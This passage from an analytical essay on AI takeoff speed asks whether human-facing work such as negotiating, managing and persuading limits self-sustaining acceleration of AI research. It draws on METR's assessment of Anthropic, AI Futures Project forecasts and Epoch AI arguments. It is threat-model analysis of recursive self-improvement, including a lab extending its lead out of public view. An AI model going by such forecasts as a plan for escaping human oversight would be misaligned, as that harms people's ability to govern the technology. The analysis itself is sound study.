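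The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, which could be a tighter limit than either condition. It also treats AI that outperforms the best human at a task as merely cheaper AI. A system with far better research taste than any person might therefore speed up progress more than the model predicts.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

Task length is a reasonable measure of difficulty for coding. If an AI system has a steady chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it will fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed such a model, and Tadepalli cites it to support his assumption.

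The assumption that difficulty rises with task length is harder to defend for work with people. An investor isn't more likely to refuse a pitch because it took longer to write. Asking a researcher by phone to give up her share of the compute might take ten minutes, but it may be much harder for an AI system than a ten-hour programming task. Signing a lease takes even less time, but an AI system lacks the standing to do it. If AI can't do some of the shortest tasks, the time horizon overstates how much of the lab's work AI can take over.

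The timed tasks also leave out much of what makes this work difficult. METR says its tasks differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. It rated each one on 16 kinds of messiness, and the average task had about three. A compute dispute between two teams has no automatic score, and most of what matters is context, such as who gave way last time. Few of the tasks were long, either. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours.

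Tadepalli also estimated how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer in GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The result was close to his main estimate, but it counts tasks instead of hours, and he notes that the two estimates are not directly comparable. Neither shows whether AI masters the tasks of other occupations in order of length.

Tadepalli weighted tasks by the working time they need, so his estimates, like Anthropic's automation index, can miss delays from waiting for people.

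A small human-only share that doesn't shrink might not show up in his estimates for some time. Suppose AI can't yet do 20% of a lab's research work. Of that, 19 points are technical and shrink at Tadepalli's central rate for software progress, while 1 point is work with people and doesn't shrink. For the first two years the human-only share would fall quickly, and the time horizon would seem to predict it well. After about two and a half years the technical part would also be down to 1 point, and most of the remaining human-only work would then be work with people. The share could never fall below 1%, so the capability condition would eventually fail however high the ratio had been. At σ = 0.5, the lab could still produce up to 10,000 times its research output without AI if all its staff could do the remaining work, or up to 100 times if they couldn't.

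## What does this mean for the speed of AI takeoff?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest part of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at it. Human-facing skills can affect it because work with people may slow the research that improves AI, and because an AI that can't persuade or manage has not yet exceeded people at everything. Estimates of takeoff speed therefore depend heavily on what the forecaster measures.

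### Where the clock starts and stops

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, which Cunningham and colleagues call an early formal model of takeoff, measures takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Those tasks include selling, managing and negotiating, so takeoff would still be under way if AI had taken over AI research but could not close a sale.

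The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, dates a series of milestones that begins inside an AI company:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
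| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A Superhuman AI Researcher could be a poor negotiator, but a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to negotiate well. Suppose the researcher arrives in 2028 and AI doesn't match the best managers and salespeople until 2033. Research inside the lab might advance rapidly within months, but the takeoff would last years by Davidson's measure.

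*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, took AI from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. Its writers then thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since revised their dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier models had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

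METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest revision, in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to show that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a lot.

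For both milestones to arrive in 2027, AI would have to match the best people at persuasion, management and every other kind of office work within months of taking over research. One method behind the November forecast extrapolates Anthropic's automation index, which is better evidence about when AI will take over research than about how soon it would gain the other skills.

### When does acceleration sustain itself?

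AI could make research twice as fast and then stop making it any faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when acceleration in AI capabilities would sustain itself, meaning that it would continue without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. To compare their condition with data, they wrote it as a product of three factors:

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

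*R* is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. *C* is AI capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* increases. As before, ε(X, Y) is the percentage by which X rises when Y rises by 1%. The first factor measures how much lasting progress a lab gets from extra research effort, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The second measures how much its research effort rises when its models improve, and the third measures how much its models improve when its algorithms become more efficient. If the product exceeds one, each gain in capability leads to faster growth in the next round.

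The researchers estimated the first factor by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They took both to be about threefold a year, so the factor is 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They estimated that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points, which makes the last factor about 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

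Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even with a gain that staff probably overstated. They expect the gain per point to rise, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

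The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. With the 10-fold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the researchers assumed. If effort were growing ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 30%.

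The fourfold figure is also out of date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff now informally put the gain from internal models at about 12 times. That increase would clear the 15% threshold if the newer models scored less than about seven points above the model behind the earlier figure. But human labour is only one part of research effort. If it counts for about half, as in Redwood Research's formula, the limit falls to about four points.

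### What a doubling implies about work with people

METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working for that to happen. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so she settled on roughly ten times, with a wide margin of error.

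Her tenfold figure means that a researcher can do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the work AI hasn't sped up originally took less than 10% of researchers' time, or if each result now requires much less of that work. Total meeting time at Anthropic has risen but meeting time per code change has fallen, which fits the second explanation. But if a typical researcher still needed four hours of meetings for what used to be a week's work, a tenfold speed-up would leave no time for anything else.

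The true speed-up may be well below tenfold. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. But even a fourfold speed-up would limit how much of the research process could still depend on people dealing with one another at their usual pace.

### If human-facing work lies outside the software loop

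A lab might be able to improve its algorithms without persuading, recruiting or managing anyone, in which case human-facing skills wouldn't slow AI research at all. The pace would depend on compute and on whether the three-factor condition held. Progress would still take time, because a lab has to train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

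In the wider economy, narrow capabilities would improve faster than broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry, for example, but slow progress in messier fields, which would include sales and management. The gap between the lab and the economy would widen as long as research kept accelerating.

People outside the labs might not notice the acceleration at first. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares the public to someone standing by a road as one car passes at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the drivers, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. Ball also expects most of the automation to happen out of public view. A company with a small technical lead could therefore greatly extend it before customers or governments realised.

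### If a small fixed share of research always needs people

Ball gives a reason to doubt that the loop can run entirely without people. If compute stays scarce, somebody has to decide which research gets it. Ball expects those decisions to remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding. If AI never takes over that work, Amdahl's law limits how much research can speed up, and self-sustaining acceleration would end well before research reached that limit.

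Suppose each extra point on the capabilities index makes AI's part of the research *g* faster, while a share *u* of the original work stays at human speed and the lab needs the two parts in fixed proportions. Once research as a whole is going *S* times as fast, the human part takes up a fraction *uS* of the lab's time. The next point on the index therefore speeds up research by only g × (1 − uS). The acceleration sustains itself while this exceeds 15%, so it ends when

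S = (1 − 0.15/g) / u

| Gain in AI's part of the work per index point | 5% human-only share | 1% human-only share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times as fast | 25 times as fast |
| 25% | 8 times as fast | 40 times as fast |
| 30% | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |

The ceilings are 20 and 100 times the original research effort. For a lab with a 5% human-only share and a 25% gain per point, acceleration would sustain itself until research was 8 times as fast. Research effort would then keep rising towards 20 times its original level, but the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would start to fall unless the lab added chips or staff. The lab would get further if the human-only and automated parts of research could partly replace each other.

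The wider economy would probably have a larger human-only share than the lab, because far more of its work is care, teaching, selling and managing. If that share were 30%, output could rise by at most about 3.3 times under the same assumptions. The gap between the lab and the wider economy would widen while research accelerated, then narrow as research slowed and other companies caught up with what the existing models could do. Catching up could take many years, and in just two years a lab researching 8 times as fast would do work that would have taken 16 years at its old pace.

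### If the human-only share shrinks as AI improves

The ceiling rises as AI learns more of the remaining work. If AI did its own part of the research instantly, research would speed up only as the human-only share fell. To meet the threshold, that share would have to shrink by about 15% for each extra point on the index. Better software alone now adds about seven points a year, so a 5% share would have to fall to about 1.7% within a year. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.6% just meets this condition, though work with people may shrink more slowly than the software tasks the estimate is based on.

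The effect on the economy depends on why the share of human-facing work in AI research shrinks. If AI learns to settle disputes, run teams and win over suppliers, other companies can use the same skills, and the economy could speed up soon after research does. That would give the shortest delay between the two and the fastest overall takeoff. But a lab could also cut its human-facing work by employing fewer people, which would remove much of the need for management without AI learning to manage anyone. Research would accelerate just as much, but a hospital or shop that still had human staff would gain nothing from the change.

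### Research first, or everything else?

Reed and Forethought both expect AI research to speed up well before most other work does, mainly because other jobs lack data. Daniel Paleka, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, agrees about the order but expects the speedup in other work to be more abrupt. Before it happens, he expects a year or two in which public models are much worse at other jobs than they could be, because the best staff are working on research ability.

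Jobs that labs have neglected could change quickly, while jobs held back by missing data would take longer, and Reed thinks most are in the second group. Missing data seems more likely to hold back human-facing work than fiction, since the internet contains millions of finished stories but few complete sales negotiations.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that even if AI could do every job, using it across the economy would add more to output than using it for research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Epoch AI attributes only about 0.4 percentage points of that, a fifth, to research and development. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

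One reply is that a sector's share of output is a poor guide to its strategic importance. Faster research in AI, chip design, cybersecurity or weapons might add little to national income and still give one country a decisive advantage, so governments competing for power may automate that research first. This reply is compatible with Epoch AI's accounting, because broad automation could produce most of the growth while faster research in a few labs determined who controlled the technology.

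Epoch AI expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers, because research takes much more than abstract reasoning. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Those six include conferring with health departments and advising physicians, which also depend on how other people respond, so this classification may understate the human-facing part of research. Several of the other eight require handling samples or equipment, which AI research seldom requires.

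There are other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, their employers know the work well, and few rules govern it. A lab, unlike a surgeon, can also tolerate many bad ideas if it finds a few good ones. The evidence so far favours this view. Anthropic's research sped up a great deal, but most companies noticed little change. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

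The survey doesn't show that the lead will last. Epoch AI thinks a lab with fixed compute would soon be unable to run enough experiments. If experiments and researchers were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machinery are in US manufacturing, where one estimate of σ is 0.7, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. The lab would then need more chips, and the people who make and pay for them work in the wider economy.

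### Delays that more skill would not remove

Laws, approvals and trust can slow a takeoff no matter how good AI becomes at dealing with people. Suppose a government required two months of outside testing before a lab could use each new model to build the next. A lab that took ten months to build a model would spend a sixth of its time on testing. If AI made the lab's own work ten times as fast, each round would still take three months, so the lab would be only four times as fast overall. However fast its own work became, it could not complete more than six rounds a year. AI could prepare the paperwork in seconds, but that would not shorten the tests.

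The AI Futures Project leaves such delays out of its dates because it assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. He also suggests that doubts about AI systems' judgment and alignment could delay the Automated Coder, since a company that can't rely on its agents has to keep engineers to check them. More persuasive agents would not give engineers a better reason to trust the code.

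Institutions can also limit the supply of compute, which would mainly slow a takeoff that lasted years. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The wider economy faces more of these delays than a lab does. A lab can let an AI system run an experiment as soon as its own managers agree, while a hospital that wants AI to treat patients may need approval from regulators, insurers and its own doctors. Even an AI better than any person at every cognitive task would have to wait for those approvals, so the economy could lag behind the labs for years. Governments could also slow the labs. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and somebody would have to persuade rival companies and governments to accept both.
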